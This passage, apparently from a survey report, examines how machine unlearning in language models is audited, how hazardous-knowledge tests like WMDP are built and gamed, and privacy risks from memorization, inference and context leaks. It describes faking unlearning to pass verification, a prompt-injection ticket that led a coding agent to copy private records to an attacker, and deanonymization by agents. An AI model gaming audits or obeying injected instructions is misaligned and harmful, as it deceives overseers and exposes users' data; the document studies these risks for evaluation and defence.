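and 100 tokens from a list of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. So the prompt had room for the answers. Room alone doesn't put them there, since the search for the prompt used fewer than ten questions. It did, however, use the original model as a guide, and that model knew many of the answers. To show that such a leak can happen, Feng and colleagues optimized a prompt on a copy of a small model that they had trained on the test questions. Given this prompt, the ordinary version of the model rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

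Measured accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. With an optimized prompt, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9 percent of the questions, but its written answers were right for only 26.3 percent. An auditor who reported only the first figure would overstate what the model could tell a user.

Feng and colleagues propose that testers limit and disclose how much information a test adds. Where a retrained model is available, there is a simpler safeguard, which is to run the whole procedure on it too. If $A_u$, $A_n$ and $A_o$ are the accuracies afterwards of the unlearned model, the never-trained model and the original one, the share of the knowledge that remains is roughly

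$$\frac{A_u-A_n}{A_o-A_n}$$

With accuracies of 60, 31 and 90 percent, the share is 49 percent, whereas dividing 60 by 90 would suggest 67.

Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the data can change the conclusion of a recovery test. *UNO* (2025) ran such a test on image generators that had unlearned one kind of picture and on generators retrained without it. Every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten pictures than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Only the result on faces suggests that information remained. The result on digits departs from the target in the other direction, since a model that retains no information should relearn at the normal rate.

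### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the weights can examine the model's internal activations as well as its answers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare these activations before and after unlearning. They train a simple classifier on each version of the model to predict whether a question belongs to the forget set, and require the two classifiers to agree. They use "residual knowledge" for what both classifiers can still predict and "unlearned knowledge" for what only the original model's activations reveal. Both are measured in bits, and neither can exceed one bit because the label is yes or no. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU.

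| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The retrained model has almost no measured residual knowledge, as it should if the measure is sound, and every unlearning method leaves at least forty times as much. SimNPO and RMU have nearly the same forget quality but differ clearly internally. Residual knowledge also correlated with how well two known attacks could reverse the unlearning, at 0.45 to 0.71 across three models, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard membership test.

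These estimates are rough, though. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to all the information about the label in the original model's numbers. All five methods started from the same model, so the total should be the same in each row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89. Goel and colleagues note that their estimates are only lower bounds.

A more basic objection is that the audit measures membership rather than knowledge. A model might register that a question concerns one of the removed authors but be unable to answer it, or answer it without registering this. RMU, for example, does best in this audit and worst in Peng and colleagues' contextual test, and Deeb and Roger found that it mostly hides facts rather than removing them. They also warn that classifiers of this kind tend to find little in RMU models even when other methods can still extract the knowledge.

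One can also measure how much unlearning changed the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares how sensitive the loss on a text is to each weight before and after unlearning, using the target material, related material the model should keep, and general text. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a benchmark of biology and cybersecurity texts, the unlearning method RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.1 percent for the target and 6.0 percent for related material, but only 0.2 percent for general text. The usual check on general text would therefore miss most of the side effects. Two other methods changed the sensitivities by no more than about 0.2 percent for any of the three kinds of text.

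Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large change does not prove removal. After RMU, the average token in the target texts was around 10,000 times less probable than before. A model never trained on the subject would also give those tokens a lower probability than the original model did, but surely not 10,000 times lower, because it would still have learned English.

### Passing a test without unlearning

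The company that has to prove removal usually also controls what the auditor sees. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show why this matters by faking unlearning in image classifiers. To fake forgetting a whole category, they adjusted only the final step, which turns internal numbers into a label. To fake forgetting particular images, they left the model unchanged, intercepted those images, and returned the sort of answer the model gives for images it has never seen. Verifiers that checked only outputs accepted these fakes 97.0 and 97.7 percent of the time.

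A chatbot could do the same with a filter that catches questions about Ilse Varn and replies "I don't know". Some proposals made in good faith come close to this. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes that companies give users evidence of deletion by showing that the unlearned model assigns their data a much lower probability than the original did. If an unlearning method leaves too small a difference, further training widens it directly. But a measure that a company has trained its model to satisfy is poor evidence of anything else, and the target margin makes each token about 400 times less probable on average, regardless of what retraining without the data would have done. In the complete system, the original model still drafts every answer and software rejects drafts that resemble the deleted data, so users get good behaviour and a convincing statistic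 even though the service still runs on the old weights.

Zhou and colleagues instead compare the model's internal numbers before and after unlearning. Their verifier measures four kinds of change, such as whether an image still has the same nearest neighbours inside the model. It accepts the unlearning if at least two of the four measures show a larger change for the forgotten images than for similar retained ones. It judged 98.9 percent of category requests and 94.9 percent of image requests correctly, and rejected over 99 percent of the fakes.

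These figures may not carry over to language models, since the main experiments used image classifiers. The method also relies on the software that reports the internal numbers, so a dishonest company could tamper with that software. And it detects change, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for removal. Scrambling the activations changes them a lot but may not remove what the model learned. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* points out that if a text had almost no influence on the weights, untraining it correctly should change nothing. A single biography among trillions of tokens may be such a text, so an honest company could fail the audit.

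### When the context supplies the information again

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even if all these difficulties disappeared and the company had the retrained model, this would not control what the model can do. Its example is a model that must not reason about tigers. To the model, a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, and a tiger is a big, striped cat. Perfect unlearning removes "tiger" but has to leave "cat", "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, give it any name, and ask about it, and the model will learn the concept from its context and reason as before.

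The argument applies even to a model that never trained on the concept, which is the best result any unlearning method can achieve. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to keep a model from producing certain content must also filter its inputs and outputs, though filters have limits too. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how much the user has to supply. A user who must already know the forbidden material to describe it gains little, but one who can paste in a document they don't understand may gain a lot. Experiments that give hazardous passages to models trained on filtered data address this question.

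One reply is that requests for erasure have a different purpose. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave privacy out of their argument, and Peng and colleagues take the opposite view of a model's ability to use removed information when it appears in the prompt. In their account, a company has to remove protected material from the model's parameters, but users who supply their own records can fairly expect the model to use them. If someone pastes Varn's biography into a prompt and the model answers "Tromsø", it has disclosed nothing from its training. A model that cannot read the biography is defective by this standard, although a developer worried about dangerous instructions might want the model to be unable to use them even when they are in the prompt.

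This reply works only when the user supplies the text. A service may have a copy of the biography in a search index, a cache or a saved note, and its software can add that copy to the context without anyone asking. Xu and colleagues therefore treat a test of the model alone as insufficient evidence about a deployed system. A company could retrain its model from scratch and pass every audit of the weights, but its service could still reveal where Varn was born if the biography remained in the search index.

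## Evaluating hazardous knowledge with and without documents

A developer may want to claim that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. One common piece of evidence is a closed-book test. If the model scores near chance on questions about the subject, the developer concludes that a system built on it cannot help. This conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. The score reflects what the model knows, and not clues in the questions.
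2. The questions are a fair sample of the knowledge someone would need.
3. A model that fails the questions lacks the knowledge, and isn't just failing to produce it.
4. The system can't make up for missing knowledge by reading documents.

Even a perfect test of the weights leaves the fourth assumption open, because many current systems can search the web.

### WMDP and its weaknesses

The usual closed-book test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The first version had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668, including 1,273 on biology. Publishing dangerous questions would be a risk, so its questions cover knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge or that someone would need to learn first.

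According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They don't claim that a high-scoring model could help, since it may be unable to combine facts into a plan. To check that the public questions are a good proxy, they used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, but both sets were closed-book tests, so the result doesn't show whether a low-scoring model would be of little help to someone with documents.

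Some of the questions are also easy to guess. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They also showed three models the options without the questions. The models were right 50 to 55 percent of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20 of them.

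Answering from the options alone can still require knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling. Both seem to happen in WMDP. When O'Brien and colleagues asked the 405 guessable questions in full, a model trained on ordinary data scored 73 percent and one trained without the subject scored 49 percent. Shortcuts can explain why the second model scored so far above chance, but they don't explain the 24-point gap, so many of these questions must also test biology.

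Better guessing can also make removed knowledge seem to return. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions after an attack meant to undo unlearning. Accuracy rose on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option 52 percent of the time on those 21, and 14 percent of the time on the other seven. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence that the model was guessing by answer length, but it fits Feng and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to guess better without learning the facts.

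O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions and built a fill-in version of the test with 1,076 questions. Software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer when it follows the question without the other options, adjusts for length and picks the most probable answer. Random guessing would still score 25 percent.

A score near chance can also hide some knowledge. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is $s=k+(1-k)/4$, so

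$$k=\frac{s-0.25}{0.75}$$

With 1,076 questions, a score of 26.8 percent has a standard error of about 1.35 points. The score is consistent with pure guessing, but also with a true score of 29.5 percent, which would mean the model knows the answers to about 6 percent of the questions, or roughly 64.

### Training without the subject

For the study *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The strict filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second model in the final stage to identify harmless documents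 among those flagged and keep them. The models trained on filtered data made slightly more than one pass through it, so that all models processed the same number of tokens.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, fill-in version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
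| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering left general ability about the same, and the filtered models scored near chance on the fill-in questions. But they still scored about nine points above chance on multiple choice, even without the guessable questions. Either the remaining questions still allowed some shortcuts, or the models could recognize answers they couldn't produce. By the formula above, even the unfiltered model knew only about 15 percent of the fill-in answers, so filtering didn't have much knowledge to prevent.

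A low score might also mean that filtering had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the harder WMDP questions, and the gap between them remained.

The best evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge comes from comparing them with models trained by circuit breaking. This method trains small adapters that push a model's internal activations for harmful text away from their usual directions, while keeping its activations for harmless text the same. The model then can no longer process harmful text normally, even when that text is in its context.

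Circuit breaking also produced low WMDP scores. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, those with circuit breaking quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models did not. As in Deeb and Roger's tests of unlearning, the unrelated text could not have taught these facts, so the models with circuit breaking must still have had them in their weights.

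### How much filtering leaves behind

Deleting documents doesn't remove every trace of a subject. On one labelled test set, the list of terms missed about 2 percent of the relevant documents. A document filter can also miss traces that are only a phrase long. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some French from occasional French phrases on English pages.

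They therefore tried removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. In another, the model still read the medical tokens, but training didn't adjust the weights to predict them, so the medical text was only context, even during training. Rathi and Radford warn that a model might still learn something about medicine this way, because it can use the medical words to help predict the words that follow.

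They measured the effect of filtering by how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, it would need about 30 times less than a model trained on filtered documents and more than 7,000 times less than one trained with tokens replaced. Yet both kinds of filtered model scored around chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. On health questions that required written answers, token filtering reduced correctness about tenfold, while document filtering had a smaller effect. So models with very different amounts of medical knowledge can score near chance on a multiple-choice exam.

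In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by training models against medical text. They removed the documents most related to medicine from the training data, then regularly applied an update during training that made some of those documents less probable. Afterwards they measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, the model with document filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, the one with token filtering needed 230,000, and the one trained against medical text needed 2.09 million.

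Greater resistance doesn't mean the knowledge is more completely absent. The model trained against medicine had training exposure to medical documents, and it was harder to teach than a model trained on data with those documents removed. It is therefore further from the counterfactual model, although it may be safer to release.

All the models eventually reached the unfiltered model's level, and 100,000 tokens is about the length of a book. Some of this rapid improvement probably came from learning how medical papers are written. In *Deep Ignorance*, which measured answers to questions, filtered models were much more resistant, even to fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related papers. But a book-length text fits easily into a context window of a million tokens, so filtering also has to be tested with documents in the context.

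### The same questions with the source text

For this test, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, that others would find hard, and that anyone could answer easily after reading the abstract. The models answered the questions first without the abstract and then with it.

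The filtered models did well once they had the abstract, while models with circuit breaking still tended to answer incorrectly. Peng and colleagues treated a similar failure to use a passage as damage from unlearning, but circuit breaking is meant to cause this failure. Combining it with filtering therefore gave some protection both with and without documents. None of the defences tested withstood combined attacks.

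The result refutes the fourth assumption for the filtered models, which lacked the answers in their weights but could read them in an abstract. It doesn't show how much these models could do with difficult documents, because the questions were supposed to be trivial for anyone who had read the abstract.

### Does it matter if the user already has the document?

Someone who can give a model the right passage could also just read it. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search tools, which people can use without a model. What matters for risk is how much the model adds:

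$$\text{uplift}=P(\text{success}\mid\text{person, documents, model})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{person, documents})$$

If one passage states the whole answer clearly, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model adds almost nothing. The model could therefore score 95 percent on an open-book test and still provide almost no uplift.

The argument is much weaker when no single passage contains the answer. Suppose a Norwegian parish register names the farm where Ilse Varn was born, and an old map shows that the farm is now part of Tromsø. A person who doesn't read Norwegian could have both documents and still not know where she was born. A model could find them, translate the register and connect it with the map. In a dangerous field, the model might also notice that two papers disagree, or explain a step that the authors assumed every reader would know.

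SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides some evidence that current models can do demanding work from technical papers. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, asked agents to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent across the tasks and in some cases exceeded the published results.

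But GPT-6.2 Astra also knows a lot of biology. A model without that background might not understand the same papers, and Cheng and colleagues found that even models with the relevant knowledge often fail to combine it with a passage. Filtering may therefore make a model less helpful with difficult documents, even if it doesn't stop the model from reading simple ones. To find out, researchers would need to give the same papers to two equally capable models, one of them trained on filtered data, and have people attempt the task with each model and with the papers alone. A first test could use a harmless subject such as medicine.

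### Providing documents only to trusted users

A model's ability to read unfamiliar material can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter a subject out of training and keep the relevant papers in a separate database. The model would have access to the database only when working for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Everyone could then use the same weights, and the company could withdraw a user's access without retraining the model.

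Li and colleagues instead propose giving ordinary users an unlearned model and approved users the original. Anthropic currently offers one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organizations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for access to Mythos. The knowledge is in the weights in both cases, so the protection depends on the safeguards. In the database proposal, bypassing the safeguards would not reveal papers that the model had never trained on and could not retrieve.

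The proposal has three weaknesses. Untrusted users could still paste in public papers, so the company would need to check inputs as well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the biology knowledge behind WMDP is easy to find online. The proposal also works only for a model that the company hosts, because people who download the weights can connect them to any database. Finally, a researcher may need help that depends on thousands of papers, and a model can use them more fully after training on them than by reading a few at a time. The company would also have to leave circuit breaking out of the version for trusted users, because circuit breaking would keep the model from using the database.

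### Testing systems with tools

Developers increasingly assess whole systems as well as what a model can recall. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* described an agent that could browse the web, run code and read a user's connected files. OpenAI decided to treat it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated additional safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for the "High" level and the more serious "Critical" level. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists biorisk knowledge alongside laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and predicting experimental results.

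Anthropic defines its risk levels by the help a model could give, so a knowledge test alone could not support its judgments about which level a model has reached. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached only the lower level. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion about that model, because it still had weaknesses that limited how well it could replace scarce experts.

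SecureBio reports knowledge tests separately from tests of agents. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline is 21.6 percent. It did equally well on a newer version of the test designed to resist shortcuts, so guessable options are unlikely to explain the result. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer and come from a version of the model with some safeguards switched off, so they measure its ability rather than the help an ordinary user would get. SecureBio doesn't state in its summary whether the model could search the web during the knowledge tests, so a reader can't tell how much of the 61 percent came from the weights.

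Testing a model on unpublished results avoids contamination through both training and search. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. It should be unable to recall the outcome or find it online, so it has to reason from what it knows about biology and what it reads in the prompt. Twenty-one results are too few for a precise score.

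### What a closed-book score adds

A closed-book score is still useful if evaluators also ask the same questions with documents. They can then compare the two scores to infer where the ability comes from and what a safeguard would have to control.

| Without documents | With documents | Likely explanation | What a safeguard has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | The model can't use text on the subject, or the questions are too hard for it | Changes to the weights that could restore the ability |
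| Near chance | High | The weights lack the facts, but the model can read them | Search results, uploaded files and access to databases |
| High | High | The model can answer from its weights | Requests and answers, even when search is off |
| High | Lower | The documents distract the model from what it knows | Requests and answers, since a user can leave the documents out |

Leading models such as GPT-6.2 Astra show hazardous knowledge in closed-book tests, and blocking dangerous web pages would leave most of that knowledge available. A developer can more realistically claim that a filtered model lacks such knowledge. If the developer publishes the model's weights, a low closed-book score is evidence that downloading them doesn't give people the missing facts. The developer must still measure how much the model helps people use documents they can already find.

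## Privacy claims about training data and prompts

Suppose a chatbot gives a stranger Ilse Varn's private email address. The model may have reproduced the address from a web page in its training data. It may have guessed the address from her name, since many addresses combine a person's name with a common provider. Or it may have copied the address from one of Varn's messages that the service had put into the context. A company can truthfully rule out one of these explanations without ruling out the other two.

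Research has concentrated on a small part of the problem. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the past decade. About 48 percent dealt with leaks of training data, and 44 percent, mostly work on private or decentralized computing, dealt with the exposure of whole conversations. The remaining 8 percent covered leaks through agents, inference from clues and the gathering of scattered public details.

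### Recitation without clues

Extraction tests can mistake a good guess for memorization when the prompt gives away part of the answer. Email addresses are especially prone to this because they often contain the owner's name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, therefore measured how much of each target $s$ was already in the prompt $p$:

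$$c(s,p)=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\nu(s),\nu(p))}{|\nu(s)|}$$

Here $\nu$ puts the text in lower case and removes spaces and punctuation, and LCS is the length of the longest run of characters that the two texts share. For phone numbers, only digits count. For email addresses, the overlap is the average of the overlaps for the part before the @ sign and for the provider's name, weighted by length.

Suppose the prompt is "The email of Ilse Varn is" and the address is Varn's full name at Gmail. The prompt contains all eight letters of the name and four of the five letters of "gmail" (in the word "email"), so the overlap is 12/13, or 0.92. If the address instead begins with a ten-character nickname that shares only two consecutive letters with the prompt, the overlap is 6/15, or 0.40.

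Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, so they could check which details were in the training data. They collected names with matching email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. In the main test, a model received the 100 tokens before a detail and continued the text by greedy decoding.

| Model size (weights) | Emails completed | Average overlap, completed / missed | Phone numbers completed | Average overlap, completed / missed |
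|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.23% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.03% | 0.89 / 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.75% | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.19% | 0.84 / 0.18 |
| 13 billion | 1.08% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.23% | 0.85 / 0.18 |

When the researchers kept only emails with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language. Many of the completed phone numbers followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

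A few successes remain. The largest model's 645 completions include a Belarusian email address with an overlap of zero and an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20. Both could be real memorization, but the measure compares characters, so it would not detect the overlap if the prompt gave a name in Cyrillic letters and the address spelled it in Latin ones.

Other tests also found little. Given only a person's name, the largest model produced the right email address for 0.06 percent of prompts. About 80 percent of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses, usually built from the name. When Luo and colleagues asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone, fewer than 0.3 percent of the results were real. These included 2,074 phone numbers, although a model that follows a country's number format will sometimes produce a real number by chance. Eight membership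 tests, run in 25 languages, did little better than guessing.

The most convincing evidence comes from 16,826 examples with email addresses that were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the models completed unseen details about as often as those they had trained on. Clues in the prompt therefore explain most of the apparent memorization in these models.

Luo and colleagues' study doesn't show that the weights contain no personal details. A model may have memorized an address that it could also have guessed from the person's name, and the test cannot distinguish memorization from guessing. Greedy decoding can also miss memorized emails that repeated sampling would find, as Hayes and colleagues showed with Pythia. The study did not cover post-training. Mireshghallah and Li think memorization is a more serious risk there because developers often train on a small dataset many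 times.

### Inference from clues in the input

A model can also infer personal details that nobody wrote down. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre common in Melbourne, on the way to work. With that comment in its context, GPT-4 used knowledge from its weights to infer that the writer lived in Melbourne.

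Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, income, location and place of birth. They had nine models guess these attributes from the comments. The best model's first guess matched the label about 85 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched about 95 percent of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers. The researchers also checked for memorization and found only a few common quotations and web addresses, so the models were not reproducing the profiles from memory.

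The labels were human judgments, mostly based on the same comments, so the 85 percent figure measures agreement with careful readers, who could also be wrong about the writer. The main result doesn't depend on the exact number. Software that removed obvious personal details from the comments did not prevent the inferences, because slang and passing remarks still revealed personal information.

Newer systems also identify the person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarized the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, removed direct identifiers and gave the summaries to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users and wrongly named 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. All the users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so people who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to identify.

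The agent could look for the answer online, but in a more recent experiment, models had to identify an author from a single text without any tools. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, yet Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time.

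This ability seems to require both context exposure to the review and training exposure to the reviewer's other writing. In a separate set of public reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 78 percent of those by people it had rated as well known to it, but fewer than 2 percent of those by people it said it didn't know at all. These ratings are only a substitute for a search of the training data, which outsiders can't examine. But the results suggest that even if a company kept a confidential letter out of training, its model could still identify the writer of a letter in its prompt from other texts it was trained on.

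### Private text in the context

A model can copy private information from its context without memorization or clever inference. An assistant arranging a meeting may read the user's email and mention a diagnosis from it in the invitation. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which an attacker wrote instructions into a customer-support ticket. A coding agent with full access to the company's database read the ticket, followed the instructions, and copied private records into the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

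In this case, the agent could read private data, received text from an outsider, and had a way to send information out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the attack. Retraining the model without the private records would not have helped.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Let $A$ be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

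$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose a model trained without Varn's record has a one-in-a-million chance of answering a certain question with Varn's address. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0, adding the record can multiply that chance by at most $e$, to about 2.7 in a million. But if ten records contain the address, adding all ten can multiply it by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises the limit to 2.2 percent. A developer who advertises such a guarantee should therefore state whether it protects one document or everything about a person.

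Now suppose that a prompt $x$ contains Varn's diagnosis. If $f$ produces an answer from the model and the prompt, the guarantee for any set $T$ of answers is

$$\Pr[f(A(D),x)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[f(A(D'),x)\in T]+\delta$$

Both sides of the inequality use the same prompt. If both models repeat the diagnosis from it with probability 0.99, the inequality holds even with $\varepsilon=0$. The guarantee limits what training on one record can add, and here a model can repeat the diagnosis without having trained on that record.

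A developer could seek a separate guarantee for the prompt by comparing answers with and without the document. A strict version would make the document nearly useless, because a user who asks about a diagnosis wants the answer to depend on that document. Differential privacy also does little against inference. A model can learn about hook turns from thousands of pages, so removing any one of them barely changes what it learns.

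### "We do not train on your data"

A company's promise not to train on customer data usually covers the text and files that a customer gives to its service. If the company keeps the promise, the customer's conversations stay out of later models' training data, so those models can't recite them from training. The promise doesn't cover what other people have published about the customer, or what earlier models learned before it took effect.

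Privacy promises may also have exceptions. According to Mireshghallah and Li, who examined policies in September 2025, OpenAI could train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, even after opting out. Anthropic kept conversations with such feedback for up to ten years. It had used consumers' conversations only when they reported them, but was changing its policy to use them unless consumers opted out. A promise that is accurate when a customer signs up can therefore be out of date a year later.

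A company can store a conversation without training on it. In 2025, ChatGPT's temporary chats could remain on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days, and a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even conversations that users had deleted. Stored text can also leak without involving a model. In January 2025, security researchers found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. More than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became searchable online after users pressed a share button.

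Saved notes and retrieval can also create privacy problems without breaking a promise not to train. They can bring stored text back into the context at a bad moment. For example, the model might mention Varn's illness aloud while Varn is using voice mode on a train. Saved notes accumulate clues as well. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites evidence that the leakage of personal attributes can build up over repeated interactions.

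| Claim, if true | Reciting training data | Inferring from clues | Repeating text in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction tests found no personal details | Evidence against it, for the prompts and number of attempts tested | Not covered | Not covered |
| Training was differentially private | Limits the effect of each protected record | Not covered | Not covered |
| "We do not train on your data" | Covers the customer's own data in later models | Not covered | Not covered |
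| "We delete conversations after 30 days" | Helps only if no training happens first | Removes old clues | Removes old text, if saved notes and files go too |
| Software removes names from prompts | Helps if the prompts later become training data | Often fails | Covers the names but not the rest |

### Appropriate flows of information

In all of these claims, privacy means keeping information in or out of some place. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy instead depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the norms of its setting. The theory describes a flow by its sender, subject, recipient, type of information and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is passed on.

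Suppose Varn's doctor uses an assistant to write a confidential referral to a specialist. It is appropriate for the assistant to include Varn's diagnosis, but it would be inappropriate to send the same diagnosis to a concert promoter. The diagnosis is in the model's context in both cases, so knowing that the model saw it there rather than in training isn't enough to determine whether sharing it is harmful.

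The theory also explains why public information can raise privacy concerns. In one of Mireshghallah and Li's examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. The name was public, but people use such details to recover passwords, and the cat's owner presumably did not publish it for that purpose.

Models have not applied these norms reliably. In a 2023 test based on contextual integrity, GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39 percent of the time and ChatGPT 57 percent, though both are now old models. A harder problem is that people disagree about the norms, so someone has to choose them before a test can count violations. An evaluator can at least keep the information the same, change the recipient, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

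### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. A developer might therefore argue that a trained model, which consists only of numbers, falls outside it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, rejected this as a general rule in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Regulators have to decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if both of these are insignificant:

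1. the likelihood that someone could directly extract personal data about the people whose data helped to develop the model, including by probabilistic methods
2. the likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, intentionally or not

The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. One greedy attempt per person would be weak evidence under this standard, since anyone can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times. Luo and colleagues' comparison with unseen people would also help a regulator, because it shows which correct answers a model could have produced without training on the person's data.

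The Board considers training and use separately. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later operation. The GDPR would still apply to any personal data that a service that uses the model collects from its users. When the Board adopted the opinion, it was planning guidelines on anonymization and on data scraping for generative AI.

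### Courts on what the weights contain

Courts in copyright cases have had to decide whether a model contains a particular work. The evidence in those cases resembles what someone would need to show that a model contains their personal data.

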